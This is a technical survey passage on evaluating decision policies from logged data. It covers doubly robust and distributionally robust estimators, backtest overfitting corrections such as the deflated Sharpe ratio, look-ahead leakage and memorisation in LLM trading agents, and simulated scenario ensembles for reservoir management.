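Suppose a clinic gives treatment B to 20% of its patients at random and treatment A to the rest. A new policy would give B to everyone. Of 1,000 logged patients, 200 received B, and 120 of those 200 recovered. Importance sampling gives each patient who received B a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, so it estimates the new policy's recovery rate as 5 × 120/1,000 = 0.60. A fitted model that is too optimistic predicts 0.70.

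A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction r̂ and uses the weighted log to correct it:

V̂ = average of { r̂(x, π(x)) + w × [r − r̂(x, a)] }

where x is the patient's recorded condition and w is zero for anyone who received A. The model implies 140 recoveries among the 200 patients, but there were only 120. The correction is therefore 5 × (−20)/1,000 = −0.10, and the estimate is 0.60.

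If the tester wrongly believes that 25% of patients received B, and so uses a weight of 4, importance sampling gives 0.48. With a correct model, the doubly robust estimate is still 0.60, because the model has no error to weight. With the optimistic model, it is 0.70 − 0.08 = 0.62. This error of 0.02 is the product of the model's error (0.10) and the relative error in the weight (20%). Bennett and colleagues describe the same structure for long sequences, where the error, apart from sampling error, is a product of the two estimation errors.

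*Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2015) extends the estimator from single decisions to sequences by making the correction at every step, working backwards from the last:

Dₜ = V̂(sₜ) + wₜ × [rₜ + γDₜ₊₁ − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

where wₜ is the action ratio for that step alone and V̂ and Q̂ come from the fitted model. On benchmark problems it was much more accurate than importance sampling. But the ratios still multiply through Dₜ₊₁. Versions that weight states avoid this product, yet van der Laan, Hubbard and colleagues (2025), in *Semiparametric Double Reinforcement Learning with Applications to Long-Term Causal Inference*, warn that they too can be unstable when the two policies overlap little over time. Their remedy restricts the form of Q, which helps if the restriction is roughly right.

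The model's predictions can also cancel out of the doubly robust estimate. In the clinic, 200 patients with a weight of 5 stand for exactly 1,000, so the estimate is 0.60 whatever recovery rate the model predicts for B. *JUBILEE* (2026), a benchmark for debt collection, contains such a case. With its estimated action probabilities, the doubly robust estimator reduces to importance sampling for any model. The two estimates then agree because they are the same calculation, so their agreement doesn't confirm either one.

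Researchers often report several estimators together. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four for each treatment policy: simulation in a model fitted to the log, fitted Q evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a weighted doubly robust estimate. If they agree, problems they don't share, such as high variance or a poor regression, are somewhat less likely. All four still need the log to cover the actions the policy would take, and they can all be wrong in the same direction if the records omit something that influenced the doctors.

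### Coverage and hidden causes

The old operator never let the reservoir fall to a storage of 15, so the log has no records at that level for importance sampling to weight. A fitted model still gives an estimate there by extrapolating. The doubly robust estimate equals the model's, because the log has no outcomes at that level to correct it.

The medical study estimates the doctors' behavior with a model and mixes in 5% uniformly random choice, so that no action has an estimated probability of zero and the weights stay finite. With ten possible actions, the minimum probability would be 0.5% and each ratio would be at most 200. The log still has no outcomes for treatments that doctors never gave.

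This problem is extreme for language models because a response's probability is a product over its tokens (words or parts of words). If the ratio of the new model's probability to the old model's is 0.99 for each token, it falls to 0.007 after 500 tokens. *OTROPE* (Xiang, Zhang and Cai, 2026) examines how to evaluate a new model using human ratings of an old model's responses. In a simulated example with little overlap, most weights were close to zero, so the doubly robust correction was negligible and the bias of the predictor, an automatic judge, remained. The paper's method instead gives more weight to rated responses that are close in meaning to the new model's responses. This is reasonable if the judge makes similar errors on similar responses.

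How much coverage is enough depends on the estimator. *A Unifying View of Coverage in Linear Off-Policy Evaluation* (Amortila, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2026) calls the right definition of coverage unclear even for linear models, and proposes a new one based on how the model's features change over time. *Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation under General Covariate Shift in Contextual Bandits* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2024) offers a more practical response. Its reward model moves towards a preset default wherever the log has few relevant cases. A cautious tester can set that default low, although the estimate then partly reflects that choice.

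Hidden confounding can bias an estimate even when coverage is good. For example, this could happen if the clinic's doctors chose the treatments themselves and preferred B for patients who looked strong, but nobody recorded that impression.

| Patients | Given A | Recovered | Given B | Recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 350 | 294 (84%) | 150 | 120 (80%) |
| Weak | 450 | 198 (44%) | 50 | 20 (40%) |
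| All | 800 | 492 (61.5%) | 200 | 140 (70%) |

The log contains only the last row. Importance sampling, a fitted model and a doubly robust estimator all estimate a recovery rate of 70% if everyone receives B and 61.5% if everyone receives A. The true rates are 60% for B and 64% for A, so all three methods rank the worse treatment higher. A larger log would narrow the confidence intervals around these estimates without correcting them.

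Randomising some decisions, with known probabilities, removes hidden confounding for those decisions. *JUBILEE* includes estimators that use only the records of randomised decisions. Where randomising is impossible, *Efficient and Sharp Off-Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding* (2025) computes a range for the policy's value instead of a single estimate. The range depends on an assumed limit to the strength of the confounding, and this assumption can't be verified from the log.

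### When the environment may change

The P terms cancelled in the importance weight because both policies faced the same system. If the system changes, the weight gains a factor at each step, the new P divided by the old, which cannot be computed from the log. Doubly robust estimators do not solve this problem. *Distributional Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (Blanchet, Si and colleagues, 2020) points out that they protect against errors in the model or the weights but still assume that the environment stays the same.

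If only the mix of cases changes and the tester knows the new mix, an extra weight on each logged case is enough to correct the estimate. For example, a patient from an age group whose share doubles counts twice. Guo and colleagues' method did better than standard ones in over 90% of comparisons where only the policy changed, and in 72% where the mix could change too.

If the new conditions are unknown, the tester can compute the worst case within a chosen distance of the logged ones. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

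KL(P‖P₀) = Σ P(y) log[P(y)/P₀(y)]

where P₀ is the logged distribution of outcomes y, P is a possible new one, and the logarithm is natural. For a loss L, the largest expected loss over all P with KL(P‖P₀) ≤ ρ is

min over α > 0 of { αρ + α log E₀[exp(L/α)] }

This dual formula replaces a search over all distributions with a search for one number, α. The expectation E₀ is under the logged conditions, so the tester can estimate it from the log, using importance weights where the old policy differed from the one being tested. Blanchet and colleagues prove that for single decisions, with a known old policy and adequate coverage, the error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n.

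Suppose the observed failure rate is 2%, with L = 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. For ρ = 0.1, the best α is about 0.56. Under the worst distribution, each failure is about 5.45 times as likely as before and each success 0.91 times as likely, so the failure rate rises to about 10.9%.

With the same ρ, the share of dry years in the earlier reservoir example could rise from 10% to about 26%. The fitted policy would then cost 3.6 million a year on average, compared with 2.5 million for the cautious one. The cautious policy has the lower worst-case average cost for any ρ above about 0.012, so the choice depends mostly on whether a shift of that size is plausible.

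Blanchet and colleagues suggest two ways to choose ρ. If data exist from several places, such as voter turnout in different cities, the tester can measure how much the data differ between places. Otherwise, the tester can raise ρ gradually and stop when the robust policy loses more performance under normal conditions than its owner will accept in exchange for protection.

Critics often say that a KL set contains many implausible changes, which makes the worst case too pessimistic. Singh, Joshi and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Under Adversarial and Interventional Shifts*, let the tester name the variables that may shift, such as patients' ages, and hold everything else fixed. This makes the bound less pessimistic but gives no protection if another variable changes. *Doubly Robust Distributionally Robust Offline Contextual Pricing* (2026) combines worst-case and doubly robust estimation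 for pricing, where the action can be any amount rather than one of a few options.

### Robust Markov decision processes

When a policy makes a sequence of decisions, a change in the system can affect every step. A Markov decision process assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A robust Markov decision process replaces the single transition distribution P(s′|s,a) with a set of possible distributions, and the evaluation assumes the worst distribution in that set for each state and action.

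Bennett and colleagues let each transition probability change by at most a factor Λ in either direction. For Λ = 2, the worst case doubles the probability of the worst third of next states and halves the rest. In general, with v(s′) for the value of the next state,

Q⁻(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ { (1/Λ) E[v(s′)] + (1 − 1/Λ) × (mean of the worst 1/(Λ+1) of v(s′)) }

Both averages are under the logged system, so the tester can estimate them from the log. If a policy has a 2% chance of failing at each of 10 steps, its chance of failing at least once is 18%. With Λ = 2, the chance per step can rise to 4% and the overall chance to about 34%.

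Evaluation is no longer easy even if the log comes from the policy being tested, because the changed system may lead the policy into states that were rare in the log. Bennett and colleagues combine an estimate of the worst-case Q with an estimate of how often the policy would visit each state in the worst case. They prove that their estimator converges to the tightest bound that Λ and the logged transitions allow. Errors in the fitted parts affect the final estimate only through their products or squares, so with 10,000 transitions those parts can have errors close to 0.1 while the final error is around 0.01 (ignoring constants). In large samples, the estimate is approximately normal, and no estimator in a broad class has a smaller variance. A tester can therefore subtract 1.64 standard errors from the estimate to get a 95% lower limit on the worst-case value.

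These guarantees cover only changes within the Λ the tester chose, and they don't show that the real change will stay within it. When the method is used for hidden confounding, it also assumes that the hidden factor is drawn anew at each step. That assumption fails for a factor such as a patient's unrecorded frailty, which lasts for the whole illness. Bennett and colleagues cite earlier work in which such persistent factors could change a policy's value by an amount that grows exponentially with the number of steps.

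The main experiment was small. It used an artificial system with two actions, 20,000 logged transitions and ten repetitions. With no change in the environment, the combined estimator's mean squared error was nearly 50 times smaller than that of the fitted Q model alone. With Λ = 4, it was only 11% smaller, well within the variation between repetitions, so the advantage was clear only when the environment had not changed.

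Later work extends the theory. *Finite-Sample Analysis of Policy Evaluation for Robust Average Reward Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that on the order of 1/ε² samples are enough to estimate a worst-case long-run average reward to within ε. *Robust Markov Decision Processes on Continuous State Spaces* (2026) handles continuous states but needs to draw samples from the candidate systems, so a log from one system would not be enough. *Towards Optimal Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses similar mathematics, but for the shift between the old and new policies in an unchanged environment.

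*Adaptive Estimation and Optimal Control in Offline Contextual MDPs without Stationarity* (2026) includes the size of the shift in its error bound, as a term that more data does not shrink. At a discount factor of 0.95, the bound multiplies this term by over 1,000 times the largest reward, so the bound is informative only for very small shifts.

### Failures that the log does not contain

The KL worst case and a factor of Λ both only reweight outcomes that are already in the data. If the log contains no failures, the KL worst case contains none either, for any finite ρ, because L is always 0 in the dual formula, the logarithm vanishes, and αρ can be made arbitrarily small. A factor of Λ has the same limitation, because Λ × 0 = 0.

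Part of this problem is ordinary sampling error. A thousand independent runs without a failure are consistent, at the 95% level, with a true failure rate of 0.3%. A tester who starts from 0.3% instead of zero gets a worst case of about 5.2% at ρ = 0.1. The higher starting rate accounts for failures that were possible under the logged conditions but happened not to occur, though not for failures that become possible only after the conditions change.

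Wasserstein sets can include outcomes that nobody has observed. The Wasserstein distance between two distributions is the smallest total cost of moving probability from one to the other, given a cost c(x,z) for moving a unit from outcome x to outcome z. Shen, Xu and Zavlanos (2023), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Policy Evaluation and Learning for Contextual Bandits*, use the squared distance, c = (x − z)². The worst expected loss within a distance ε is then

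min over λ ≥ 0 of { ελ + E₀[ max over z of (L(z) − λ(x − z)²) ] }

The inner maximum ranges over all possible outcomes z, whether or not they occur in the log.

Suppose every logged month sent 40 units past the town, which floods above 50. Moving a month to the flood threshold means a squared distance of 10² = 100, so a budget of ε = 5 allows floods in about 5% of months. If every month had sent 45 units, the squared distance would be only 25, and the worst case would be floods in 20% of months. The KL worst case is zero for both logs, although the town came much closer to flooding in the second.

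These figures depend on how distance is measured. With plain instead of squared distance and a budget of 0.5, the first log still gives 5%, but the second gives 10%. The tester must also list the possible outcomes and know the loss for each, including those that have never occurred. This is fairly easy for flows past a town, but in a clinic someone has to decide how far apart two patients' conditions are. Shen and colleagues suggest that the tester can assign the maximum loss to an unseen outcome whose loss is unknown.

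Wang, Gao and Zha apply Wasserstein sets to sequences and derive confidence limits for a policy's value in a changed environment. Their method and that of Shen and colleagues still require coverage, meaning that the old policy must have had some chance of taking every action in every state. When this holds, the Wasserstein distance extends the test to unseen failures close to logged outcomes. It suits floods, because a flow of 49 is close to a flood. It is much less useful for a gate that jams, because the flows recorded beforehand may look the same as in any other month.

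## Correcting a backtest for selection and leaked information

Replay and off-policy evaluation each score one policy at a time, but developers usually score many policies on the same record and keep the best. The winner's score is then too high on average, even if each score is unbiased on its own. Every score combines the policy's true value with an error that depends on how well the policy happened to suit that record, so choosing the highest score favours policies with lucky errors, and that luck does not carry over to new data. In finance, where trading rules are easy to invent and test, researchers call this backtest overfitting.

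### The best of many useless strategies

Traders often score a strategy by its Sharpe ratio, which is its average return above that of a safe asset, such as government bills, divided by the standard deviation of those excess returns. With mean μ and standard deviation σ per period, and q periods a year, the annual figure is

SR = (μ/σ) × √q

A strategy that earns 0.05% a day above the safe rate, with a standard deviation of 1%, has a Sharpe ratio of 0.05 × √252 ≈ 0.79.

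A strategy without skill has a true Sharpe ratio of zero, but an estimate from y years of data varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√y. Bailey, Borwein and colleagues (2014), in *Pseudo-Mathematics and Financial Charlatanism*, use this to calculate how good the best of N such strategies will look:

E[best SR] ≈ M(N)/√y, with M(N) = (1 − γ) Z⁻¹[1 − 1/N] + γ Z⁻¹[1 − 1/(Ne)]

Here Z⁻¹ converts a probability into a point on the standard normal curve, γ ≈ 0.577 is the Euler–Mascheroni constant and e ≈ 2.718. For ten strategies and one year, the two values of Z⁻¹ are 1.28 and 1.79, so the expected best Sharpe ratio is 0.423 × 1.28 + 0.577 × 1.79 ≈ 1.57. All ten strategies, including the winner, have an expected future Sharpe ratio of zero. A rule with seven yes-or-no settings has 128 variants, and their expected best Sharpe ratio is above 2.6.

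Solving for y gives the minimum backtest length in years:

MinBTL ≈ [M(N)/SR*]² < 2 ln(N)/SR*²

where SR* is the Sharpe ratio that the best useless strategy should not exceed on average. For 45 strategies, M is 2.24, so a threshold of 1 requires about 5 years. A developer with five years of data should therefore try at most about 45 independent strategies. Even 45 is not safe, because the best of 45 useless strategies then has a Sharpe ratio of 1 on average and will often exceed it. Bailey and colleagues describe the minimum length as necessary but not sufficient.

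The same arithmetic applies to any score with roughly normal errors. If a reservoir operator compares ten equally good release rules, and each estimated cost has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.3 million a year, the cheapest rule will look, on average, about 0.47 million a year cheaper than it is.

The formula assumes that returns are independent and follow one normal distribution, and that the N trials are independent. Trials are rarely independent, because developers mostly test small variations of the same idea, and this makes the formula too strict. Bailey and colleagues generated 1,000 daily prices at random and searched 8,800 monthly trading rules that differed in entry day, holding period, stop-loss and direction. The best rule had a Sharpe ratio of 1.27, and a test that ignored the search gave a less than 1% chance that its true value was below zero. If the rules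 had been independent, the expected best would have been about 1.9. An expected best of 1.27 corresponds to about 100 independent trials, although one simulation is only a rough guide to the effective number of independent trials.

Dependence between returns can make a backtest less informative than its length suggests. If each day's return has a correlation of 0.2 with the previous day's, and the correlation shrinks by the same factor with each additional day between returns, five years of data are only as informative as a little over three years of independent returns. Fat-tailed returns can also make the estimated Sharpe ratio less reliable than a formula that assumes normally distributed returns implies.

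The winning strategy's later results can be worse than average, not just average, if good results tend to be followed by bad ones. Bailey and colleagues simulated strategies whose accumulated gains drifted back to a long-run level, with half of any deviation disappearing in about 138 observations. The strategies that performed best in the first half of the data tended to perform worst in the second. Bailey and colleagues conclude that a good backtest can signal future losses without controls for overfitting. Results from real strategies are more consistent with a large decline in performance than with a reversal from gains to losses.

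### What happened to real strategies

*All that Glitters Is Not Gold* (Wiecki, Campbell and colleagues, 2016) studied 888 trading algorithms from Quantopian, a website where members of the public wrote and backtested them. Each algorithm had at least six months of market data from after its development. The backtest Sharpe ratio explained less than 2.5% of the variation in later performance (R² < 0.025, or a correlation below 0.16).

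Overfitting only partly explains such a low figure. An annual Sharpe ratio estimated from six months of returns has a standard error of about 1.4. If the algorithms' true Sharpe ratios had a standard deviation of 0.5, those true ratios would explain only about 11% of the variation in six-month results. The gap between backtest and later performance was larger for strategies that their developers had backtested more often, which is better evidence of overfitting.

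Backtests still contained useful information. Volatility, the largest fall from a peak and whether the strategy hedged its positions were better predictors than the Sharpe ratio. A machine-learning model that combined many such features reached an R² of 0.17 on algorithms excluded from its training data.

Professional strategies also did much worse after launch. *Quantifying Backtest Overfitting in Alternative Beta Strategies* (Suhonen, Lennkh and Perez, 2016) examined 215 rule-based strategies that global investment banks had developed and promoted. The median fall in the Sharpe ratio between backtest and live use was 73%. *Live Performance of Alternative Beta Products*, by LeCompte, gives the median Sharpe ratios as 1.20 in the backtests and 0.31 in live use between 2005 and 2015.

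The expected-maximum formula can show whether selection could explain a fall of this size. The backtests lasted 10.7 years on average, according to Mathematical Investor's *Backtest overfitting in smart beta investments* (2017), so a typical backtest Sharpe ratio has a standard error of about 0.31. If every variant had a true Sharpe ratio of 0.31, the highest backtest ratio among about 300 independent variants would average 1.20. If none had any skill, reaching that average would take more than 10,000 variants. A bank could plausibly have tried a few hundred, so selection may explain the whole fall. But the live period also included the financial crisis and years of near-zero interest rates, and some of these strategies may have worked before conditions changed.

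### Counting trials and separating the data

Every correction for selection needs some account of what the developer tried, including abandoned candidates. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains how to count them with an example of four prompts and three memory settings, which make 12 configurations. A developer who runs each configuration five times chooses among 12 candidates when picking the best average, but among 60 when picking the best single run. The developer's log can also miss trials run elsewhere, since thousands of people have tested ideas on the same public share prices.

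Walk-forward testing scores a policy only on data from after the period used to fit it. With a 20-year record, the tester fits the policy to years 1–10 and scores it on year 11, then refits it to years 1–11 and scores it on year 12, continuing through year 20. The tester then combines the results from the ten test years into one score. For a reservoir, the tester must also carry the computed storage from one test year into the next. The score applies to a procedure that refits the policy every year, so it doesn't directly apply to a policy that the operator will fit once and leave unchanged.

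A developer who runs 20 designs through the same walk-forward test and keeps the best is selecting on the test years. Even if no design has any skill, the expected best Sharpe ratio over ten test years is about 0.6. Bailey and colleagues note that a single hold-out period has the same problem, because the hold-out method does not adjust for how many models the developer tried.

In a discussion on Quantopian's forum, Wiecki thought walk-forward testing might help but would not fully solve the problem. He advised members to run fewer backtests, reserve the most recent six months of data, and test on them only once, at the end. Using the reserved data once avoids selection on it, but six months is a weak test. Over that period, a strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 1 has about a 24% chance of losing money relative to the safe asset, and a useless strategy has a 50% chance of beating it.

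Training and test periods can also share information. Suppose a policy is trained to predict returns over the next 20 days. The training example for day 1,000 then uses prices up to day 1,020, so a test that starts on day 1,001 includes prices already used in training. The tester can remove this overlap by dropping the last 20 training examples. In cross-validation, each block of the record serves as the test in turn, so training data can also come from after the test block, and the tester needs a gap on that side too.

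Conditions that persist require a longer gap between training and test data. In the simulation where half of a deviation disappears in 138 observations, about 90% of it remains after 20. For a reservoir, a gap of a few weeks would do little to prevent leakage if a three-year drought spanned the boundary.

### Measuring the effect of selection

The probability of backtest overfitting is the share of data splits in which the policy that wins on one half of the record falls below the median on the other half. The tester divides the record into equal blocks, uses every possible half of them to choose a winner, and ranks that winner on the remaining blocks. Suppose four rules had these annual returns, in per cent:

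| Rule | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 1 | −2 | 0 |
| B | −1 | 8 | 1 | −2 |
| C | −1 | −2 | 8 | 2 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

There are six ways to choose two of the four years. Rule A has the highest total return over years 1 and 2 and over years 1 and 4, rule B over years 2 and 3, and rule C over years 3 and 4. In each of these four cases, the winning rule comes last over the other two years. Rule D wins over years 1 and 3 and over years 2 and 4, so in both cases it also comes first over the other two years. The estimated probability of overfitting is therefore 4/6, or 67%.

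A tester who used all four years would choose D, which looks sensible. The 67% therefore describes how unreliable it is to select from two years of data, not the probability that D is a bad rule. Xu and colleagues point out that it also isn't the probability of losing money, because a policy can fall below the median and still make a profit. The method needs every candidate's returns in every period, so a table of average results is not enough.

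The deflated Sharpe ratio instead adjusts the winner's score for the size of the search. It is

DSR = Z[ (SR − SR₀) × √(T − 1) / √(1 − g₃SR + (g₄ − 1)SR²/4) ]

where Z is the standard normal distribution function, T is the number of returns, and g₃ and g₄ are their skewness and kurtosis, which measure asymmetry and the weight of the tails. The Sharpe ratios are per observation and not annual. The benchmark SR₀ is the expected best from a search without skill, calculated as M(N) times the standard deviation of the Sharpe ratios across trials.

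For five years of daily returns with an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.5, a skewness of −1 and a kurtosis of 10, the formula gives 99.9% without an adjustment for selection (SR₀ = 0). If the strategy is the best of 45 independent trials whose annual Sharpe ratios have a standard deviation of 0.45, the benchmark rises to about 1.0 a year and the result falls to about 86%, below the usual 95% standard. Most of this change comes from the trial count, so an incomplete log of trials can easily reverse the conclusion.

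### Tests that allow repeated looks

These methods suit a search that has finished. In practice, developers check results as new data arrive, drop weak candidates, add others and stop when one looks good. Each check gives a useless policy another chance to pass, and an automated research agent can run thousands of checks.

Benhamou, Ohana and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Stop the Backtest Yet?*, propose a procedure called Promote that stays valid under continuous checking. It treats evidence as winnings from a bet. Each trading rule starts with 1 unit of imaginary money, and on every later day the tester multiplies it by

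1 + λY

where λ is the fraction staked and Y is the rule's return after costs, scaled and capped to lie between −1 and 1. If the expected value of Y is never positive, the imaginary money has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. A tester can therefore look every day and stop at any time without raising the error rate above 5%.

With several candidates, the tester divides this 5% among them. If 24 rules receive equal shares, each must reach 24 × 20 = 480. The tester may add rules later, including close copies of earlier ones, but the shares of all rules ever tested must total no more than 5%. A developer can use past data to invent a rule, but only returns from after the rule is registered count as evidence for it.

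Benhamou and colleagues tested 24 calendar rules, such as buying around the turn of the month, on 3,000 artificial histories. They made these by randomly reversing the signs of real returns, so no rule had an edge. When ordinary significance tests were repeated as the data arrived, at least one useless rule passed in 94.5% of the histories. No rule passed Promote in any history, and the 95% upper limit on Promote's error rate was 0.13%. In another simulation, a program chose candidates because they had done well in the past. Repeated ordinary tests then made at least one error in 93% of cases, compared with 1.8% for Promote.

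The protection requires a lot of evidence. When the researchers added an edge worth 14.4% a year before costs, Promote detected it in 70% of histories, and half of those detections took more than 2,327 trading days, or about nine years. It detected an edge of 9.6% in only 8% of histories. A test with the same threshold, applied only once at the end, detected the larger edge in 67% of histories. Continuous checking therefore didn't reduce the chance of detection, and the strict threshold causes the delay.

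On real prices from 2015 to 2026, Promote approved none of the 24 rules. The strongest reached 1.93, below the approval threshold of 480. Repeated ordinary tests approved a January rule for industry portfolios in January 2016, and that rule lost 0.9% a year over the whole test period.

### Overfitted release rules at Folsom Reservoir

Reservoir policies can overfit to chance events in a record in the same way. An optimiser may find a rule that empties the reservoir just before the largest recorded flood and refills it just before the longest drought, but that rule may do badly if the events come in another order. *Bootstrap Aggregation and Cross-Validation Methods to Reduce Overfitting in Reservoir Control Policy Search*, by Brodeur, Herman and Steinschneider (2020), tests remedies for this at Folsom. Its policies are decision trees, which choose a release through a series of yes-or-no questions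 about conditions. The study resampled daily inflows using a reconstruction of inflows from before modern measurement.

Bootstrap aggregation, or bagging, fits policies to many resampled versions of the record and combines their decisions. If five fitted rules would release 22, 25, 26, 30 and 37 units in the same month, the combined policy might release the average, 28. Averaging partly cancels errors that come from the particular order of events in one version. Cross-validation chooses among policies by their performance on inflows that the optimiser did not use.

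At Folsom, choosing policies on separate data and combining them improved the balance between water supply and flood risk on new inflows with the same amount of computation, but only some ways of combining them helped. This is plausible because, in a closed loop, averaging two good policies can produce a poor one. If one policy releases 80 units before a storm and another releases none because it kept the reservoir low all winter, the average release of 40 may suit neither situation.

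Bagging, like the financial corrections, makes better use of the record. Resampling can reorder the recorded months, but it cannot produce a month with more inflow than any of them.

### Information from the future

A backtest can also be too favourable because the policy received information that did not exist at the time of the decision. This is called look-ahead leakage, and it can inflate the score even when the developer tests only one policy and never tunes it.

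Mistimed data can leak future information into a backtest. In *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, Wang (2026) tested a rule that buys a share after a headline about good results or a better outlook and bets against it after a bad one. The rule earned 0.32% per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by calendar date, but lost 0.067% when Wang used the time of publication and traded at the next opening price. Companies often publish results after the market closes, so matching by date let the rule trade at prices from before the news.

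The choice of assets can leak information too. The 56 large American companies in Wang's benchmark, held in equal amounts, gained 40.1% in 2020, compared with 17.2% for a fund that tracks the S&P 500 index. Wang had chosen companies that are large today, and many of them are large because their shares rose. The winner of Quantopian's first contest wrote on the site's forum that he had searched the web for the best-performing shares of the backtest period and built his algorithm from those. The algorithm did very well during the one-month contest and then collapsed as the market fell.

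To check a backtest for leaks of future information, Wang replays an agent's recorded decisions on copies of the market in which all prices and headlines after a chosen day are random. If anything the agent received up to that day changes, future information has leaked. The check caught all 48 planted leaks when the random data began just after a day on which the agent made a decision. With the benchmark's original dates, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 runs, because the agents traded only every fifth day and never on those dates.

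That check cannot detect information a pretrained language model learned from its training data. Training text up to 2023 may include reports that a company's shares soared in 2021, so a backtest of that model on 2021 is not a test on unseen data, even if every headline has the correct timestamp.

*Profit Mirage* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) compared five trading agents, all built on GPT-4o, before and after the model's training cutoff of October 2023. It used two six-month periods with similar market returns, 13.79% in 2021 and 13.35% in 2024. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51–62% lower in the later period, and their total returns 50–72% lower.

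Memorisation could explain why the agents did worse after the cutoff, but so could other differences between the two periods. Periods with the same market return can differ in volatility or in which shares did well, and the agents' developers may have tuned them on earlier data. Xu and colleagues warn that a decline after the cutoff is not enough on its own to show memorisation. All five agents also traded the same two short periods, so their declines are far from independent.

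Li and colleagues used other tests to check whether language models were recalling market history. Three models scored 85–93% on questions about past prices and market events, so they clearly knew much of that history. When the researchers altered the news, prices and indicators given to the agents, 69–82% of predictions stayed the same. An agent that relied on memory would behave this way, but so would one that recommended buying almost regardless of the data.

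Their fine-tuning experiment gives more direct evidence of memorisation's effects. They trained two smaller models further on market data from 2020 to 2022. Accuracy on the first half of 2022, within the training period, rose from 52% to 72% in one model and from 55% to 77% in the other. On unseen data, accuracy fell by about a fifth in both. Memorisation can therefore improve backtest results while making later predictions worse, although these models' exposure to market data was much more concentrated than in ordinary pretraining.

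Wang found that a model can memorize past share-price moves without trading better. When OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna was asked how particular shares had moved in 2022, without being given any data, its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the true moves, compared with 0.25 for periods after its cutoff. Yet its forecasts were no better with companies' real names than with the names hidden. Across the benchmark, agents given real names and dates earned 1.3 percentage points more on average, but their positions were also more exposed to the market. Wang tested different models and agents from those of Li and colleagues, so both findings may be right.

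Across 91 runs with six models, Wang found no statistically significant alpha, the return left after accounting for exposure to the market and to common investment styles. A single run was unlikely to show one, because its alpha would have had to reach about 14% a year to be significant. The average over all runs is more informative, at −2.3% a year with a 95% interval from −4.7% to 0.1%. Runs of the same model that differed only in random seed ended 5.2 percentage points apart on average, so picking the best run would add considerable selection bias.

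Testing only on data from after the training cutoff reduces the memory problem but leaves a short record. The expected best Sharpe ratio among ten useless strategies is about 2.2 over six months of data, compared with 1.57 over a full year.

Xu and colleagues reviewed 18 published studies of trading agents and found none that corrected for the number of configurations tried. Of the 16 papers where model memory was relevant, 11 disclosed nothing about it. One agent's developers chose the risk setting that gave the highest return in the test period. The reviewers picked the papers for variety, so these counts don't give a rate for the whole field, and a missing disclosure doesn't show how much a result was inflated.

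### Overfitting or a change of regime

A policy can do worse after deployment because its backtest was lucky or because conditions have changed, and the timing of the decline gives some indication of which. A policy that was only lucky never had an advantage, so its results should drop as soon as the data used to choose it end. If a policy performs as expected for several years of live use and then fails, a change in conditions becomes a more likely explanation.

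Rejected rules provide a better comparison. Suppose ten similar rules had an average Sharpe ratio of 0.2 in the backtest and the winner had 1.5. If the average later stays at 0.2 and the winner falls to about that level, selection explains the decline. If the average drops to −0.5, conditions have probably worsened for all such rules. The comparison needs several years of later data to be reliable, and it is possible only if the developer kept the rejected rules.

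By this reasoning, the Quantopian result suggests overfitting, because a change in the market would not obviously hurt algorithms more if they had been backtested more often. The bank strategies are harder to classify because they ran in different years and their rejected variants are unknown.

Corrections for selection account only for the luck involved in picking the best of many backtests. The minimum backtest length and the deflated Sharpe ratio assume that future returns will come from the same distribution as past ones. Even if an engineer had written the fitted reservoir rule in advance and tried no other, so that no correction was needed, an inflow of 140 units would still flood the town. Most of the splits used to estimate the probability of backtest overfitting mix early and late blocks, which partly hides a lasting change between them. Walk-forward testing keeps the data in time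 order, so its score reflects changes that occurred within the record. To learn about other changes, the tester has to create different conditions, for example by withholding whole regimes or generating synthetic prices.

Benhamou and colleagues note that under their procedure, a rule can earn approval in good early years and keep it after its advantage has gone, because the evidence accumulates and never expires. They suggest giving each approval an end date and requiring new evidence for renewal, with a fresh share of the error budget. Under one schedule they propose, a rule in a family of 24 would need to reach a threshold of about 790 for its first approval and about 3,200 for its first renewal, counting only returns after the restart. In their simulations, even a threshold of 480 typically took about nine years to reach with an edge of 14.4% a year, so conditions could easily change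 again before the renewal test finished.

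## Building an ensemble of simulated scenarios

Simulated scenarios let a tester run a policy on events that never happened. Some generators only rearrange the historical record, while others can produce larger floods than any in it. Most ensembles use one or more of the seven types of generator below.

| Generator | What goes in | What stays fixed | Can it leave the recorded range? |
|---|---|---|---|
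| Resampled blocks | the record and a block length | every recorded value, and the order within each block | not for single values, but totals over longer periods can |
| Correlated random series | averages, spreads and correlations from the record, plus an assumed distribution | those estimates | yes, as far as the assumed distribution allows |
| Regime switching | a list of regimes, the chances of switching, and inputs for each regime | the list and the switching rule | durations can; values depend on how the tester draws them |
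| Learned generator | one or many records and a neural network | the patterns the network has learned | sometimes, in ways that are hard to predict |
| Physical projections | physical equations and assumed emissions | the equations | yes |
| Scaled extremes | a past event and a multiplier | the event's shape and timing | yes, by the chosen multiplier |
| Parameter sweep | a range for each uncertain quantity | the structure of the model | yes, up to the ends of the ranges |

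### Reordering the record

Block resampling cuts the record into pieces, draws pieces at random with replacement, and joins them into a new series. Suppose each piece is one year of a 60-year record. The driest year is missing from about 36% of the new 60-year series and appears at least twice in about 26%. In 1.6% of the new series it occurs twice in a row, so the reservoir has to get through a longer drought than any in the record, even though no month is drier than the driest on record.

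Block length is a compromise. Drawing single months would scatter a three-year drought across the series, while ten-year blocks would keep it together but leave only six separate blocks to draw from. *Stochastic inflows and seasonal water value at Manantali* (2026), a study of a West African reservoir, reports that blocking improved one joint score of its inflow scenarios. The scenarios still missed the lowest flows, when holding back water should be most valuable.

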